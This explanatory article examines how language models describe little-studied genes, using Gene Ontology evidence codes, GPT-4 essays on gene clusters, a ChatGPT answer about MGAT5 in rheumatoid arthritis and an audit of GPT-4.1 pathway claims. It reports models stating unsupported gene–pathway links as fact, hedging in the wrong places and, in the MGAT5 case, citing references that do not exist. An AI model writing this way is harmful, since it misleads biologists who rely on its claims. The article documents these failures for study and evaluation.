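# How language models explain little-studied genes: unsupported gene–pathway links stated as fact

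## What counts as evidence that a gene belongs to a pathway?

Biologists now use large language models to look up and interpret what genes do. A model's answer about a well-studied gene can reflect a large literature. When few laboratories have examined a gene, the model often writes an equally fluent answer that places it in a named pathway and presents the link as established, although no published experiment connects the two. Molecular biology has a fairly explicit standard of evidence for judging such answers.

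### Genes, pathways and the databases that record them

A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell copies into RNA. For most genes relevant here, the cell then translates the RNA into a protein, a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape and does a job such as cutting or carrying another molecule. Some genes produce a functional RNA but no protein, so curators (the specialists who maintain biological databases) use the term "gene product" for both proteins and functional RNAs. A pathway is a series of molecular interactions in a cell that together produce an effect. For example, vitamin B12 arrives from the diet in an inactive form, and several proteins in turn remove part of it, hold it and pass it on until enzymes can use it. A gene–pathway link is the claim that a gene's product takes part in such a series or regulates it.

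An annotation is a database record of what a gene or its product does, along with the kind of evidence for that claim. The largest common scheme is the Gene Ontology (GO), which consists of a controlled vocabulary of functions and the annotations that link genes to it. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes three aspects: the molecular function a gene product performs, the cellular component where it performs that function, and the biological process to which the function contributes. Pathways fall under biological process. By July 2025, GO held 1,135,364 experimentally supported annotations, which curators had drawn from more than 185,000 publications.

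GO also distinguishes a stronger and a weaker link between a gene product and a process. According to Gene Ontology's *Introduction to GO annotations*, curators write "involved in" when the product's molecular function is integral to the process, and "acts upstream of or within" when they do not know the mechanism linking the two. A generated explanation that replaces the weaker relation with the stronger one contains a claim the curators did not make.

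UniProt is a catalogue of proteins in which curators describe each protein's function in free text. Reactome is a database that describes human biology reaction by reaction. *The Reactome Knowledgebase 2026* (Ragueneau, Gong and colleagues, 2025) reports that in September 2025 the database contained 11,630 human gene products in 16,002 reactions, grouped into 2,825 pathways. Reactome's editors select a minimum set of authoritative papers to cite for each process and, where possible, rely on two or more independent expert views for a reaction. They acknowledge that Reactome covers only a fraction of human molecular physiology.

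### Grades of evidence, from experiment to nothing

The strongest support for a link is a direct experiment on the gene or its product. Di Bernardo and Cheeseman (2026), in *Affinage*, set a strict version of this rule for a language-model pipeline that extracts findings about human genes from published abstracts. The pipeline accepts binding partners found by co-immunoprecipitation (pulling one protein out of a cell extract with an antibody and checking what comes along), enzyme activities measured in a test tube, and pathway positions worked out by genetic epistasis. In an epistasis experiment, a geneticist disables two genes separately and then together. If the double mutant looks like only one of the single mutants, this helps to order the two genes within a pathway. Each kind of experiment has limits. Binding doesn't show what effect the contact has, an enzyme may have an activity in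 a test tube that it rarely has in a cell, and epistasis can order two genes whose products never touch. Well-founded links therefore tend to rest on several kinds of experiment.

Association and co-expression are weaker evidence. Expression of two genes may rise and fall together across tissue samples, or a gene variant may be more common among patients, because of a third factor. Di Bernardo and Cheeseman exclude such findings, along with unvalidated computational predictions. GO is more permissive. It has a code for inference from an expression pattern and classifies it as experimental, so the word "experimental" in a database doesn't necessarily mean that someone has demonstrated a mechanism.

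A third kind of support comes from related genes. Evolution often preserves function, so a gene's role in mice or yeast suggests what its human counterpart does. The strength of this inference depends partly on whether a curator reviewed it. In the Gene Ontology (GO) phylogenetic project, curators model where in a family tree a function arose or disappeared, and each resulting annotation can be traced to the experiments behind it. Automated transfers are not individually reviewed and, according to the *Guide to GO evidence codes*, "cannot generally be traced to an experimental source". A curator-reviewed inference arguably deserves more trust than a bare correlation, even though it involves no new measurement of the gene in question.

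Evidence is weaker still when a paper mentions both a gene and a pathway but nobody tested a relation between them. Some genes have no evidence linking them to any pathway, not even a mention in the same paper.

GO summarizes most of this in short evidence codes. The table lists the ones that recur in gene records. Several of the example experiments come from *Experimental-confirmation and functional-annotation of predicted proteins in the chicken genome*.

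| Code | Full name | What stands behind the annotation |
|---|---|---|
| IDA | Inferred from Direct Assay | An enzyme assay, reconstitution in a test tube, cell fractionation |
| IMP | Inferred from Mutant Phenotype | A change in the organism or cell after mutation, knockout or RNA interference |
| IGI | Inferred from Genetic Interaction | Suppressor or synthetic-lethal mutants, rescue experiments |
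| IPI | Inferred from Physical Interaction | Two-hybrid tests and other binding experiments |
| IEP | Inferred from Expression Pattern | Where, when or how strongly the gene is active |
| IBA | Inferred from Biological aspect of Ancestor | A reviewed evolutionary model built on experiments in related genes |
| TAS | Traceable Author Statement | A statement by the authors of the cited reference |
| IEA | Inferred from Electronic Annotation | An automated transfer without individual review |
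| ND | No biological Data available | A literature search that found no usable evidence |

### Two records compared

The gene MMACHC has a well-supported link to the metabolism of cobalamin (vitamin B12). NCBI's *MMACHC metabolism of cobalamin associated C*, a gene page of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information updated in April 2026, lists the annotation "involved in cobalamin metabolic process" four times, with the evidence codes IDA, IMP, IBA and TAS. According to Affinage's summary of one of the experiments, from 2009, researchers tracked radioactive cobalt through cultured cells and found that the MMACHC protein removes the cyanide group from the dietary form of the vitamin, and that skin cells from patients with a defective gene failed to carry out a related conversion. The study therefore combined an enzyme assay with a loss-of-function test. Reactome gives the protein's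 position in the pathway more precisely, placing it in a complex with the protein MMADHC, from which the vitamin passes to the next pair of proteins.

The same NCBI page has a prose summary from October 2009, which says the protein's exact function "is not known". Its proposed role, binding and transporting the vitamin, is based on a resemblance to a bacterial protein. A few lines down, the page lists the protein's preferred name as cyanocobalamin reductase, after the enzyme activity that researchers have since established. Curators added the coded annotations but did not update the summary. Prose about a gene can therefore lag behind the evidence by more than fifteen years, even on an official page.

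ANKRD39 is the opposite case. Its name refers to ankyrin repeats, a structural motif common to many proteins, so it is little guide to what the protein does. As of October 2024, the GO section of NCBI's *ANKRD39 ankyrin repeat domain 39* has one line each for function, process and component, all with the code ND. Curators at Mouse Genome Informatics reviewed the literature on the mouse counterpart and found no experimental evidence for a molecular function. When the pipeline behind Affinage (2026) searched for papers on the human gene in June 2026, it retrieved two, both on Alzheimer's disease, and extracted no mechanistic finding from either. Large surveys have located the protein in the cytoplasm and the nucleus and found four proteins that purify along with it, but nobody has used these observations to demonstrate a role for it.

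*ANKRD39 ankyrin repeat domain 39*, the China National GeneBank (CNGB) copy of the NCBI entry, has a summary from April 2022 that was no longer on the NCBI page in October 2024. The summary contains three predictions, including that the protein belongs to two complexes built around BRCA1, a well-known DNA repair protein. A reader who sees only the copy will find a pathway for the gene, with the word "predicted" as the only warning.

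### Missing, contradicted and false

A gene with an empty record may still have a function or take part in a given pathway. GO's curators work under the open-world assumption, which means that a statement absent from the database may be true because the database is incomplete. An annotation can be missing because nobody has done the experiment, or because curators have not yet reached the paper that reports it. The Alliance of Genome Resources' *Special GO terms* explains that the narrower code ND means curators looked and found no peer-reviewed literature that supports an annotation, although papers may mention the gene product. ND describes only the literature on a certain date, so a gene with this code may still have a function.

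It is therefore necessary to keep three judgements apart:

- An unsupported link is one for which a search finds no direct published evidence. It may still be true.
- A contradicted link is one that published evidence speaks against.
- A false link is one that does not hold in the cell, whatever anyone has published.

LENG8 shows that an unsupported link between a gene and a pathway isn't necessarily false. Di Bernardo and Cheeseman found that all five papers on this gene's mechanism appeared in 2025 and 2026. The papers describe a protein that helps send faulty RNA to be destroyed instead of letting it leave the nucleus. A claim in 2024 that LENG8 had this role would have been unsupported but, as far as the later papers show, correct.

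A gene–pathway link is contradicted only when there is evidence against it. GO has a NOT modifier, which curators attach when an experiment has shown that a gene product cannot carry out an expected activity, or when its sequence has lost an essential active site. They do not use it for negative or inconclusive results. A single failed attempt to detect an interaction is therefore not recorded, and contradicted links are much rarer in the database than untested ones. When laboratories have an unresolved disagreement, GO can contain both a positive and a NOT annotation for the same gene and term.

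A link can also lose its support when a paper behind it is retracted. Ragueneau and colleagues checked Reactome's nearly 40,000 references against lists of retracted papers and found 62 matches, 51 of which they judged unusable. They removed 18 reactions and revised 66. The loss is small, but each removed reaction had counted as a supported link until the check.

The open-world assumption also makes errors harder to measure. *Phylogenetic Profiling*, a study of function prediction, notes that counting every prediction absent from the reference database as wrong biases the results, because some of those predictions are correct but not yet recorded. The same caution applies to any audit of language models that uses GO or Reactome as its answer key. Such an audit can show that a link lacks support in the database, but determining whether the link is false requires laboratory experiments.

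### Why some genes have almost no literature

How often this problem arises depends on how many genes resemble ANKRD39. Experiments on the gene itself support at least one GO annotation for 68% of human protein-coding genes, and Aleksander and colleagues raise the figure to 84% by adding reviewed inferences from related genes. Only 47% have such reviewed annotations in all three GO aspects, so a gene that counts as annotated may have a known location but no known process. Other counts use different definitions. Affinage yields no usable account of mechanism for about a tenth of human genes. *PomBase in 2026* reports that 616 of the 5,058 protein-coding genes in fission yeast have no known role in any broad biological process.

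Research attention is far more uneven than these percentages suggest. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) found that 5% of human protein-coding genes account for half of the publications. The 16% of genes that researchers had reported by 1991 still accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. To find out why, the team trained a statistical model to predict the number of papers on a gene from 430 chemical, physical and biological features. The predicted and actual rankings correlated at 0.64, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and a model using only 15 of the features did almost as well. These were mostly properties that made a gene easy to study with older methods, such as abundant RNA and protein. Adding the number of papers on related genes in other organisms raised the correlation to 0.87.

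Importance explains some of the difference in how much attention genes receive, but not most of it. The most-studied genes received 13 times as much attention as the least-studied, but were only around three to five times more likely to be sensitive to damaging mutations or to turn up in genetic studies of human traits.

Modern experiments that measure all genes at once have not evened this out, because little-studied genes appear in the data but researchers leave them out when writing up the results. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues, 2024) examines 148 studies of gene activity, which together found 18,295 genes that changed in at least one experiment. The titles and abstracts of those studies named 161 of these genes, and those were much better studied than the rest. Anyone who learns biology from abstracts will therefore rarely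 read about little-studied genes.

Little-studied genes can still have important functions. In *Functional unknomics*, Rocha, Jayaram and colleagues (2023) built the "Unknome" database, which gives each family of related proteins a "knownness" score based on the number of its GO annotations, with more weight for more reliable evidence codes. They then used RNA interference to suppress the activity of 260 fruit-fly genes that scored very low and have human counterparts. In 62 cases (24%), all or nearly all of the flies failed to reach adulthood. RNA interference can also affect unintended genes, as they acknowledge, so some of the 62 may be errors, but the proportion makes it unlikely that genes go unstudied because they do nothing. Among protein families with a human member, the share scoring 2 or less has fallen slowly, from 43% to 23% in ten years.

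### How a language model produces an answer

A language model learns from text of this uneven kind. Developers train it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of documents, and after each error they adjust its parameters, the very large set of numbers that make up the model. Research papers, database entries and outdated copies of those entries all change the same parameters, and the model keeps no record of which document contributed what. To answer a question, it computes a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. This procedure does not attach an evidence code or a reference to a claim. A model can write a citation, but unless it has a search tool or a supplied document to work from, it generates the citation token by token as well. It can therefore state that MMACHC processes vitamin B12 and that ANKRD39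 takes part in DNA repair with the same confidence, though the first claim rests on enzyme assays and the second on a withdrawn prediction or on no document at all. Huang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), who built the test collection *SciHorizon-Gene*, noticed in preliminary trials that models often invented descriptions of sparsely annotated genes. Because token selection usually involves chance, a second user who asks the same question may also get a different pathway for the same gene.

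## What does a model write when the literature has no link?

In *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function*, Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 what a set of sixteen proteins do together. The set included ANKRD39, the gene whose Gene Ontology record consists of three ND codes. GPT-4's explanation, published in full with its references, places ANKRD39 among the regulators of a system that marks proteins for destruction. It does not indicate that this placement has no experimental support.

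The list was a gene set, meaning genes that an experiment has grouped together, for example because a drug switched them all on or because their proteins bind to one another. To find out what the genes have in common, researchers usually use functional enrichment analysis. It compares the list with recorded lists, such as all the genes that GO assigns to one process, and reports those that overlap with it more than chance would explain. This method can only find functions that curators have already recorded. Lists that match nothing on record are often the most interesting, and a biologist has to read about each gene in them to work out a common function. Hu and colleagues tested whether a language model could do this instead.

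### The prompt and the random lists

The five models tested were OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's Gemini Pro, Mistral AI's Mixtral Instruct, and Meta's Llama 2 70b, all without a search tool. All five versions date from the second half of 2023, so the error rates below describe models of that generation.

In the preprint of the same title, Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues (2023) print the whole prompt. They cast the model as an assistant to a molecular biologist and ask for a critical analysis of "this system of interacting proteins", based on what it learned in training. The model must name the main process and give a confidence score between 0 and 1, which should depend on the proportion of the proteins involved. They tell it to be factual, avoid vague names, and group the proteins and discuss their interplay instead of listing facts about each one. If the model finds no prominent process,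 it should answer "System of unrelated proteins" and give a score of zero. One worked example follows, in which five well-known genes all relate to the pancreas and blood sugar.

The prompt gave the models a way to decline a whole list, but not a single protein. If a model had information about fifteen proteins but none about the sixteenth, it had no set phrase for saying so, and the instructions encouraged it to connect the proteins. The scoring rule adds to this, because each protein the model assigns to the process, with or without evidence, supports a higher score.

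For the first test, Hu and colleagues drew 1,000 gene sets from GO's biological processes, withheld the curators' names and had GPT-4 propose its own. A separate model trained on biomedical vocabulary scored how close the two names were in meaning. In 60% of cases, GPT-4's name was closer to the correct one than to at least 95% of all other GO process names, and in another 13% it described a broader process that included the correct one. The rest were mismatches. For example, GPT-4 proposed "Regulation of Wnt signaling and cellular stress response" for a set of genes that inhibit the formation of fat cells. A mismatched name can still be correct, because a few genes can share more than one process. GPT-4 proposed lymphocyte homing for three genes that GO lists under the growth of branches on dendritic cells, and the genes are important for both. On a subset of 100 gene sets, four of the five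 models did about equally well and Llama 2 did worse.

The second test measured whether the models could distinguish real gene sets from meaningless ones. For 100 GO terms, the team replaced half of the genes with random ones in one version and all of them in another. GPT-4 gave at least medium confidence to 96% of the real sets. It was less confident about the half-random sets and declined to name 87% of the fully random ones. The other models were often confident about random sets, and Llama 2's confidence scores did not fall significantly even when every gene was random. GPT-3.5 matched GPT-4 at naming real sets but was much worse at recognizing random ones. GPT-4 was also more cautious than enrichment analysis, the standard statistical method, which found no significant match for 73% of the fully random sets and nearly always found one for the half-random sets.

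GPT-4 could therefore abstain when the prompt defined abstention as an answer. But it was judging whether the genes in a list belonged together, not whether each gene's function was known. It should decline to name a random list of famous genes, even though the literature describes every one of them. When a coherent list includes one unstudied gene, GPT-4 still names the list, and the name covers that gene too.

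Hu and colleagues then moved from GO's lists to 300 clusters from experiments: 126 sets of genes that responded to drugs, 48 that responded to viral infection, and 126 groups of interacting proteins from cancer research. GPT-4 named 135 of them and returned no name for the other 165, while enrichment analysis found at least one significant term for 229. Many of the names applied to only a few genes in the cluster or to a great many outside it, so the team measured the overlap between each cluster and the genes that belong to its proposed name. When they required an overlap of at least 20%, 21 of GPT-4's names remained and only 4 from enrichment analysis.

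This comparison has a weakness that matters for little-studied genes, because it counts genes differently for the two methods. For enrichment analysis, a gene counts towards the overlap if GO's records contain it. For GPT-4, a gene counts if the model's own essay cites it in support of the name. GPT-4 extracted these genes using a second prompt with instructions to leave out conjectures, but it could recognize a conjecture only by its wording, so a guess stated as fact improves the score.

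### One essay, read closely

The sixteen proteins make up cluster NeST:2-105, one of the groups from the cancer data. Most have to do with ubiquitin, a small protein that cells attach to other proteins, often to mark them for destruction. Complexes called ubiquitin ligases carry out the last step of this attachment. In a cullin–RING ligase, a cullin protein is the scaffold, and an interchangeable adaptor protein binds the target protein. The cluster contains five adaptors of the Kelch-like family (KLHL2, KLHL3, KLHL12, KLHL22 and KLHL25), three members of the KCTD family (KCTD9, KCTD11 and SHKBP1), RHOBTB2, RHOBTB3 and BTBD9. The remaining members are ANKRD39 and four WNK kinases, enzymes that affect blood pressure by controlling salt transport in the kidney.

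GPT-4 named the cluster "Regulation of cullin–RING ubiquitin ligase (CRL) complexes" with a confidence of 0.85. This is a good overall label. The strongest statistical match from enrichment analysis was negative regulation of pancreatic juice secretion, based on three of the cluster's genes. The most relevant GO term, protein ubiquitination, covers eight of the sixteen proteins. Hu and colleagues credit GPT-4's essay with connecting all sixteen to ubiquitin ligases, but the way it connects the eight that the GO term doesn't cover is a problem.

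GPT-4 mentioned ANKRD39 only once in the essay, in the first paragraph, where it listed the protein with eleven others that "share a common theme in their involvement" with cullin–RING ligases. It added that these proteins often serve as adaptors or regulators. Judging by their titles, the three papers attached to the paragraph are about KLHL22, RHOBTB3 and KLHL3. Hu and colleagues call ANKRD39 understudied and justify its inclusion by a predicted ubiquitin transferase activity, an annotation transferred automatically from related proteins. GPT-4 did not write "predicted", and even if the prediction were correct, it would not make ANKRD39 a regulator of cullin–RING ligases. The withdrawn NCBI summary of 2022 makes predictions about BRCA1 complexes but does not mention cullin–RING ligases.

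GPT-4 was far more careful about the WNK kinases. It wrote that they "do not directly interact with CRL complexes" and that ubiquitin can modulate their activity, "suggesting a potential indirect link". The caution was misplaced, because laboratories had demonstrated a direct link ten years earlier. *The CUL3–KLHL3 E3 ligase complex mutated in Gordon's hypertension syndrome* (Ohta, Schumacher and colleagues, 2013) reports that KLHL3 pulled out of human cells had WNK kinases and cullin 3 attached to it. A ligase assembled from purified cullin 3 and KLHL3 attached ubiquitin to WNK1, but not when the KLHL3 had a mutation that causes an inherited form of high blood pressure. Reducing cullin 3 in cells raised the level of WNK1. *Sequence and structural variations determining the recruitment of WNK kinases* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the KLHL3 ligase directs the destruction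 of all four WNK kinases, and that a crystal structure shows how KLHL3 binds its target sequence in them. BioGRID, a database of molecular interactions, also lists a paper whose title reports that KLHL2 binds WNK kinases and attaches ubiquitin to them.

KLHL2 and KLHL3 are both in the cluster. One of the essay's references has KLHL3, cullin 3 and WNK signalling together in its title, but it is listed under the paragraphs on other proteins. Hu and colleagues themselves call the association of WNK1 with ubiquitination speculative, because the WNK kinases might only be targets of the ligases or might be integral to how they work. The experiments on KLHL3 show that the kinases are targets, but not whether they are also integral.

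After denying a published link, GPT-4 connected the kinases to the ligase by another route in its next paragraph. It wrote, this time without hedging, that SHKBP1 "acts as an adaptor that links WNK kinases to the CRL3 complex", the ligase built on cullin 3. The paper it cited, *Structural complexity in the KCTD family of Cullin3-dependent E3 ubiquitin ligases* (Pinkas, Sanvitale and colleagues, 2017), reports a dissociation constant of 87 nanomolar between one domain of SHKBP1 and cullin 3, which indicates strong binding. This supports the link to the CRL3 complex, but the paper does not mention WNK kinases and leaves the identification of the family's targets to future work. Since the cluster came from data on interacting proteins, SHKBP1 and the WNK kinases may well associate in some way, but the paper contains no evidence that they do.

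A reference can fit so badly because GPT-4 did not write the essay from it. Hu and colleagues added the references afterwards with a separate procedure:

1. GPT-4 extracts the gene names and up to three functional keywords from a finished paragraph.
2. A program searches PubMed, the US index of biomedical papers, for titles or abstracts that contain at least one of the genes and one of the keywords.
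3. The program ranks the results, with preference for abstracts that mention more of the genes.
4. GPT-4 reads the title and abstract of the top three and decides whether each supports one or more statements in the paragraph.

A paper passes as a reference if it confirms one statement in a paragraph, even if it does not address another. The abstract by Pinkas and colleagues describes SHKBP1 binding to cullin 3, so it qualifies. The reference then appears to support the whole sentence.

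The closing summary is firmer than the body of the essay, although GPT-4 introduced no new evidence in between. A few paragraphs earlier, GPT-4 wrote that the activity of the WNK kinases "can be modulated" by ubiquitin. In the summary, it wrote that the kinases "are subject to regulation by ubiquitination", though it kept a "may" in the clause on whether the other proteins of the cluster help with it. In the last sentence, it wrote without qualification that the interplay of these proteins "ensures precise control of protein degradation". The firmer wording is closer to the truth about the WNK kinases, but across the essay the strength of the wording bears little relation to the strength of the evidence. GPT-4 stated a link for ANKRD39 as fact with no experiment behind it, while hedging a link that is supported by binding experiments and a crystal structure.

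### What four reviewers found in 403 sentences

An audit of a larger sample is more informative than one essay, which could be unrepresentative. Four scientists from the team checked 403 sentences that GPT-4 had written about 20 of the experimental clusters. They searched NCBI's gene pages and then PubMed, and counted a sentence as verified only if they found evidence for every fact in it. They marked it as unverified if they found nothing after about ten minutes of searching.

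Of the 403 sentences checked, 354 (88%) were verified. In 15 of the others, GPT-4 gave a gene the wrong function. For example, it wrote that WDTC1 helps regulate the cell cycle and cell death, but the literature describes a ubiquitin ligase with a role in forming fat tissue. In the remaining 34, GPT-4 speculated about what a gene does. This second category corresponds to gap-filling.

The references were less reliable than the sentences. Of the 489 references the procedure attached, 106 (22%) did not verifiably support their statements. The reviewers read only titles and abstracts, so some of the 106 papers may contain the evidence in their main text. The reviewers may also have accepted references that support only part of a sentence. The abstract of the SHKBP1 reference, for example, clearly supports one fact in its sentence, but the paper has nothing on the other.

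Hu and colleagues define hallucination as the generation of "plausible but unverifiable or nonfactual statements". This covers both unsupported and false links, so the 12% of sentences that failed the check are not necessarily all false. The 88% that passed also doesn't measure how reliable the essays are on poorly annotated genes. The reviewers counted sentences, and an essay on a typical cluster consists largely of statements about well-studied proteins, which any gene page confirms. One sentence about an unstudied protein among a dozen of these has little effect on the percentage, and the audit doesn't break the results down by how well studied each gene is. The reviewers also co-wrote the study, and the ten-minute limit makes the count of unverified statements depend on how quickly a reviewer can find a paper.

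GPT-4 hedged some of its speculation. In an essay on another cluster, it wrote that renin, a blood-pressure enzyme, is not directly related to the transport process it had chosen as the theme but "may be affected by vesicular trafficking processes". The reviewers could not verify this, and Hu and colleagues marked it in the preprint as an unverified statement in an unassertive tone. The hedge makes it much better for a reader than the sentence on ANKRD39. But in biological prose "may" can mean anything from a conclusion that three experiments nearly prove to a possibility that nobody has looked at, and a reader can't tell which from the word alone. GPT-4 also used "may" in its sentence on RHOBTB2 and RHOBTB3, whose role in cullin 3 ligases is the subject of a 2008 paper.

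### The forms of gap-filling

The links that GPT-4 supplied in these essays follow a few patterns, most of which biologists also use to form hypotheses. Curators use several of them too, but they attach an evidence code, which the generated text usually lacks.

A model may infer a link from the gene family, extending what most members do to all of them. GPT-4 wrote that the KCTD proteins, "such as KCTD9 and KCTD11", take part in the assembly and regulation of cullin–RING ligases. The literature supports this for the two proteins it named, but the claim is wrong for the family as a whole. Pinkas and colleagues tested KCTD16 in two ways and found no binding to cullin 3. KCTD16 instead serves, along with KCTD8 and KCTD12, as an accessory part of a receptor for the neurotransmitter GABA. *A BTB extension and ion-binding domain contribute to the pentameric structure*, a later study of the protein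 KCTD1, confirms that not all of the 25 human family members bind cullin 3. If the cluster had contained KCTD16 instead of KCTD9, the same sentence would have read just as well but stated a link that the evidence contradicts.

A model can infer a gene's role from the other genes in the list. The renin essay concerns NeST:2-123, a cluster of thirteen proteins, several of which sort cargo inside the cell. Three others, TMEM9, TMEM123 and TMEM189, are named only for being in a membrane. GPT-4 acknowledged that their functions are "less well-characterized", but argued that membrane proteins often play roles in transport and signalling, so these three potentially contribute to the trafficking system. The same argument would fit thousands of proteins, and only the rest of the list connects it to trafficking. Judging by their titles, the attached papers deal with TMEM9 and a relative of it, but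 not with TMEM123 or TMEM189.

In the same essay, GPT-4 treated SNRPA1, part of the machinery that edits RNA in the nucleus, differently. It wrote that the protein has no direct relation to the theme and that its presence slightly lowered the confidence score. SNRPA1's known function kept GPT-4 from drawing it into the theme, a safeguard the membrane proteins lacked. GPT-4 probably also based its claim about ANKRD39 partly on the rest of the list, but an outside reader can't determine whether it drew on the other genes, the old prediction or both.

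**From another species.** On NRDE2, also in that cluster, GPT-4 wrote that it "is thought to be involved in nuclear RNAi", a way of silencing genes with small RNA molecules. Only one of the three attached papers reports this role in its title, and that paper is about the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. The title of the mouse paper gives the protein a role in RNA splicing, and the third paper describes how it restrains a complex that breaks down RNA. The protein is named for its function in worms, which makes the transfer especially easy to make. GPT-4 hedged with "less characterized" and "thought to be", but it didn't mention that the role was reported in a worm, which a reader would need to know to judge the claim.

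An unsupported link can come from co-mention, when two names that occur in the same paper end up in a sentence that relates them. The text of a GPT-4 essay doesn't show whether this happened while GPT-4 was writing it. Co-mention is visible in the procedure for adding references, because the search looks for a gene and a keyword in the same title or abstract. The SHKBP1 reference was added this way. GPT-4 then read the abstracts, which was supposed to remove papers that only mention the right words, but it let the 106 unsupportive references through.

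**From association to mechanism.** When a gene's activity differs between patients and healthy people, or is only suggested to differ, a model can turn that into a chain of causes from the gene to the disease. This is a form of overclaim, and it is the most convincing of the five because each step is familiar biology.

### A mechanism for MGAT5 in rheumatoid arthritis

The clearest example of a step from association to mechanism comes from *The benefits and pitfalls of machine learning for biomarker discovery*, a review of machine learning in medicine by Ng, Masarone and colleagues (2023). They trained a classifier on gene activity in the blood of 45 patients with rheumatoid arthritis and 34 healthy people, then scored how much each gene contributed to the classification. One of the genes that stood out was MGAT5, which was consistently less active in the patients. MGAT5 encodes an enzyme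 that modifies the sugar chains on proteins. Researchers have studied the gene and connected it with several autoimmune diseases, but the literature largely lacks a link to rheumatoid arthritis. Open Targets, a database that scores the evidence for gene–disease associations from 0 to 1, gave that link 0.002, compared with 0.35 for the best-supported gene among those that stood out.

Ng and colleagues asked ChatGPT what mechanism links MGAT5 to the disease. ChatGPT answered that studies had shown MGAT5 to be more active in the joint lining of patients, and that this goes along with inflammation and joint damage. It then said that more MGAT5 may lead to more highly branched sugar chains on immune cells, which may help these cells bind inflammatory signalling molecules, which leads to more inflammation and damage. It gave several references.

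None of the references exists. Ng and colleagues also found that the statements generally had no specific support in rheumatoid arthritis. ChatGPT had generalized from a range of immune diseases, including lupus and multiple sclerosis. Ng and colleagues describe hallucination as output that neither the input nor the model's training data supports, which is narrower than the definition in the gene-set study. Under their description, the answer is a borderline case of hallucination, because the training data may well have supported each part of it for another disease.

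The direction of the effect is also doubtful. In the blood data, MGAT5 was less active in patients. This doesn't necessarily contradict ChatGPT's answer, because blood and joint lining are different tissues. But Ng and colleagues also cite work in which mice without the gene developed an autoimmune condition, which they consider consistent with the lower activity in patients. Both findings suggest that too little MGAT5 promotes disease, whereas the mechanism ChatGPT described requires too much. The blood result is itself weak evidence, since the classifier was trained on only a few dozen people and, as Ng and colleagues warn, probably overfit that small sample.

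The hedges are again in the wrong place. ChatGPT introduced the raised activity with "Studies have shown" and only began to write "may" when it came to the sugar chains. The observation needed a real study behind it, but there was no reference to check it against. A careful reader would conclude from the wording that the observation is solid and only the explanation is tentative. The question also assumed that a mechanism exists, so ChatGPT would have had to reject that premise to answer that none was known.

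Ng and colleagues nevertheless call the scenario "highly plausible" and arguably worth investigating. They compare the answer to a creative writing exercise in which the model extends information about MGAT5 in other diseases to a new one. A laboratory could test the hypothesis by measuring MGAT5 in patients' joint tissue and comparing it with healthy tissue, but ChatGPT had presented that measurement as already done.

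## How often are the links unsupported, and for which genes?

Published error rates for what language models write about lists of genes range from zero to about 30%. The studies tested different models and genes and defined support differently, and changing the definition alone can shift the rate by tens of percentage points. Most of the studies used well-studied genes, so their rates may not apply to a little-studied gene such as ANKRD39.

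### Real pathways that the genes do not support

In *PathGround*, Ye (2026) separately measured three things that a single accuracy score would combine: whether the pathway a model names exists, whether the submitted genes support it, and whether the model overclaims in its reason for naming it. Ye gave 229 lists of human genes to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, without a search tool or database. For each list, the model had to name three to five pathways from Reactome or KEGG, another large collection of pathway maps, and give a one-sentence reason for each. Ye instructed it to claim a pathway only if several of the genes take part in it. A program then compared the answers with the lists of member genes for 314 KEGG and 1,593 Reactome pathways.

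The lists are synthetic, so their origin is known. Most (162) contain 10, 20 or 30 genes from a single pathway. In 33 others, 6 of the 20 genes come from outside the pathway, and 14 lists combine genes from two unrelated pathways. Another 14 are decoys, with 5 genes from a famous pathway and 15 from a less prominent one. The last six imitate the output of a gene-activity experiment.

To test existence, the program removed generic words such as "signaling" from a title and looked for a sufficiently similar title in the two databases. Its test for support was numerical. If G is the submitted list and P is the set of genes in the named pathway, the list supports the pathway when

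|G ∩ P| ≥ 3, and either Pr(X ≥ |G ∩ P|) ≤ 0.05 or |G ∩ P| / |G| ≥ 0.08.

Here |G ∩ P| is the number of genes that the list and the pathway share, and X is the number that a random list of the same length, drawn from the 12,120 genes in the two databases, would share with the pathway. At least three genes on the list must belong to the pathway, and the overlap must either be unlikely to arise by chance or make up at least 8% of the list. The longest of these lists has 32 genes, so three shared genes always make up more than 8% of the list and are enough to satisfy the rule.

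GPT-4.1 made 1,019 claims. Averaged over the lists, 96.7% of them named a real pathway, which the genes supported in 70.8% of claims and did not support in 25.9%. The remaining 3.3% matched no pathway title, although several were paraphrases of real ones. Ye also scored pathway titles drawn at random from the databases. The genes supported only 4.8% of these, even though all of them exist, so checking that a pathway exists shows almost nothing about whether the genes support it. For conventional enrichment analysis, which consults the databases as it runs, the supported share was 97.9%.

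One of the decoy lists contains fifteen genes from the TCA cycle, a central part of the cell's energy metabolism, and two from interferon signalling, part of the defence against viruses. GPT-4.1 named five pathways for this list, and four of them failed. Interferon signalling failed because two genes were too few. For a list built on Notch, a pathway that cells use to communicate during development, the model added an antigen presentation pathway that shares no genes with the list.

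The unsupported claims mostly involved well-known pathways. Ubiquitin-mediated proteolysis, where GPT-4 had placed ANKRD39, came up 23 times, MAPK signalling 12 times and p53 signalling 9 times. Ye points out that these pathways share kinases, ubiquitin ligases and immune genes with many other pathways, so a few genes are enough to make one of these pathways sound plausible.

A reader could not have identified the unsupported claims by their wording. The program flagged a reason as an overclaim if it described a pathway as activated, inhibited, driven or causally responsible, and as mixed if it also contained more careful language, such as "participate in". Overclaims made up 1.3% of the reasons, and mixed ones 7.4%. The wording was cautious in 93.8% of the unsupported claims and 91.2% of the supported ones. Ye regards the overclaim rate as a lower bound, because the program's word list misses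 phrases such as "plays a central role in". The program also counts "involved in" as cautious, whereas GO's curators reserve that phrase for the stronger of their two relations.

### How much the threshold matters

Ye rescored the same stored answers under other rules. Support rose to 84.6% when two shared genes were enough and fell to 49.9% when five were required, so the same GPT-4.1 answers could be described as about 15% or 50% unsupported, depending on the rule. Across all 48 combinations of thresholds, support stayed between 49.5% and 85.4%, well below the 96.7% for existence. Support never exceeded 8% for random titles and never fell below 89% for enrichment analysis, so the ranking of the methods is much more reliable than any single rate.

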